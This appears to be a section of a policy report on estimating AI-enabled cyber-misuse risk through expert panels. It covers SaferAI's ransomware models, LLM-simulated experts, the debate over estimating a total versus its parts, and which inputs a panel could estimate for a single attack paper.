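### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

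The closest thing to a full elicitation of misuse risk from AI is a set of nine risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk. The models cover scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues used past incidents and expert review to estimate yearly losses without AI. They then estimated how each factor in those losses, such as the number of attackers, would change if attackers had AI models of various abilities.

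Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the organisers approached agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave estimates and reasons, discussed them in an online workshop and then answered again. Covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 estimates from each expert, so the organisers skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. SaferAI estimated that eliciting estimates for one scenario takes about $10,000 and eight weeks.

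Even experienced people made mistakes. One expert seems to have overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate only a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some did and others hardly did.

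#### Combining the answers

The models combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges.

Keeping each expert's answers together changes the estimate. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempts with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attempts with a 1% chance. Their totals are 100 successes and one success, an average of 50.5. If the simulation instead paired attempts and success rates at random, the average over all four combinations would be about 30, and about half of the runs would use a combination that neither expert gave.

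#### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated five cybersecurity experts by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, written descriptions of imaginary ones. They compared the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of the nine people. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the estimates together could make the human panel's figure for the increase in total risk more than ten times as high as the simulated panel's.

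The simulated experts also produced some strange results. In two scenarios, current AI seemed to reduce the total harm. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part was an effect of their narrow ranges. For quantities, the models calculate the average from a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

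If the lowest value is 5, the most likely 10 and the highest 100, the mean is about 24. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to 5–15, the mean falls to 10, so the estimated harm more than halves even though nobody has given a reason to expect fewer attacks.

Lorenz and Fritz, one of whom also worked on the SaferAI models, tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The panels saw other AI agents' scores on a set of security tasks and predicted how well another agent had done. The two leading models' predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when using the mean of the other agents' scores. But across all the models tested, the true values fell inside the panels' plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time.

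These questions were also much easier than the question of how many criminals will try an attack, because the panels had closely related results to work from. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tasks, the predictions were little better than noise. Simulated experts are practical for testing wording and finding ambiguous questions before a human panel meets, but the evidence so far doesn't support using them in place of people for the numbers that matter most.

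### The total or its parts

In an online discussion of the SaferAI models, a critic argued that the approach might be worse than asking experts directly how much damage a particular AI model would do in a year. Multiplying separate factors leaves out the ways they affect one another. More attackers may join in when an attack proves profitable, and defenders may spend more when their losses grow. The easiest victims also run out. An expert can account for these effects when estimating the total, but not when answering ten narrow questions.

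SaferAI's team replied that their experts had found narrow questions easier to answer. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts led to better judgements, though they accepted that these findings might not apply to their models. They also worried that experts who gave only a total would imagine different scenarios without saying so, and nobody could then tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. Defenders also could not tell from a total alone which part of an attack to make harder.

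The critic was not persuaded by the claim that narrow questions make agreement easier. If experts agree on every part but disagree on the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organiser hides that disagreement by choosing one way to combine them. SaferAI's team conceded that their models treat the factors as independent and defences as fixed. They hope to ask experts about both the parts and the total in future, and to use the answers about totals to check the models. Neither side has tested which method is more accurate.

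Suppose an estimate multiplies four inputs, and experts are typically wrong by a factor of three on each. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four inputs are too high, or all four too low, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. In that case, asking experts for the total directly is better only if they can guess it to within a factor of 81, and the surveys of biological risk don't suggest that they easily can.

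The critic's objection about missing effects is stronger, because estimating each input more carefully will not correct for them. In the worked example, attacks tripled after publication, which almost cancelled the benefit of faster repair, and none of the five basic inputs would have shown this.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* built an estimate from parts. It found that if AI helped more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it gave similar medians. This is weaker evidence that the two approaches agree if the reviewers saw the paper's figure before choosing their own, because they would then be likely to stay close to it.

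An organiser can avoid that problem by first asking each expert for the total number of extra successful attacks the purchasing-agent paper would cause in a year, and then for the parts. If an expert's total is 20 but her parts multiply to 200, the facilitator can ask why they differ. She may have made a mistake or know of an effect that the formula leaves out.

### What a panel could estimate for one paper

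The table gives a judgement of how well experts could estimate each input for the purchasing-agent paper, based on what they can observe and how accurate their estimates have been elsewhere.

| Input | Whom to ask | Possible test question | Likely quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation rate (m) | Vendors' engineers, customers' administrators | Repair dates for other reported flaws | Good |
| Success probability (S) | People who have built similar attacks, people who teach novices | Results of a trial with an older attack | Fair, probably too high for novices |
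| Rediscovery rate (r) | Reward programs, rival researchers | Duplicate reports in the next three months | Fair for ordinary bugs, poor for new ideas |
| Prior availability (p) | Investigators, people who monitor criminal forums | Whether a blind search finds an older attack | Poor |
| Attempts and loss per success | Investigators, insurers | Attempts logged by decoy agents | Poor |

Expert estimates are least reliable for attempts and losses, which accounted for about half of the 9,000-fold range in the worked estimate, so a panel would do little to narrow the dollar figure. It would help more in deciding whether to publish, because that depends mainly on how much publication speeds up the repair. Vendors' engineers know the most about this, but they may prefer publication to be delayed, so the panel should also include people who have reported flaws to the same companies.

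A panel carries the same risk of a leak as a pre-publication trial, but not every member needs the details of the technique. An insurer can estimate the loss from stolen customer records without knowing how the thieves got them, and an administrator can say how fast her company installs updates. Only the people who estimate S, r and p need to know much about the technique.

None of the surveys and models described above estimated the uplift from a single paper. The NSABB judged two individual papers, but it voted on whether to publish them and did not estimate how much misuse either would add. An elicitation for one paper could be fairly small, with perhaps ten or so answers from each expert, compared with up to 50 for SaferAI's ransomware scenario. If it took the same eight weeks, it would fit within a 90-day embargo, and the vendors could start on a fix while the panel was still meeting.
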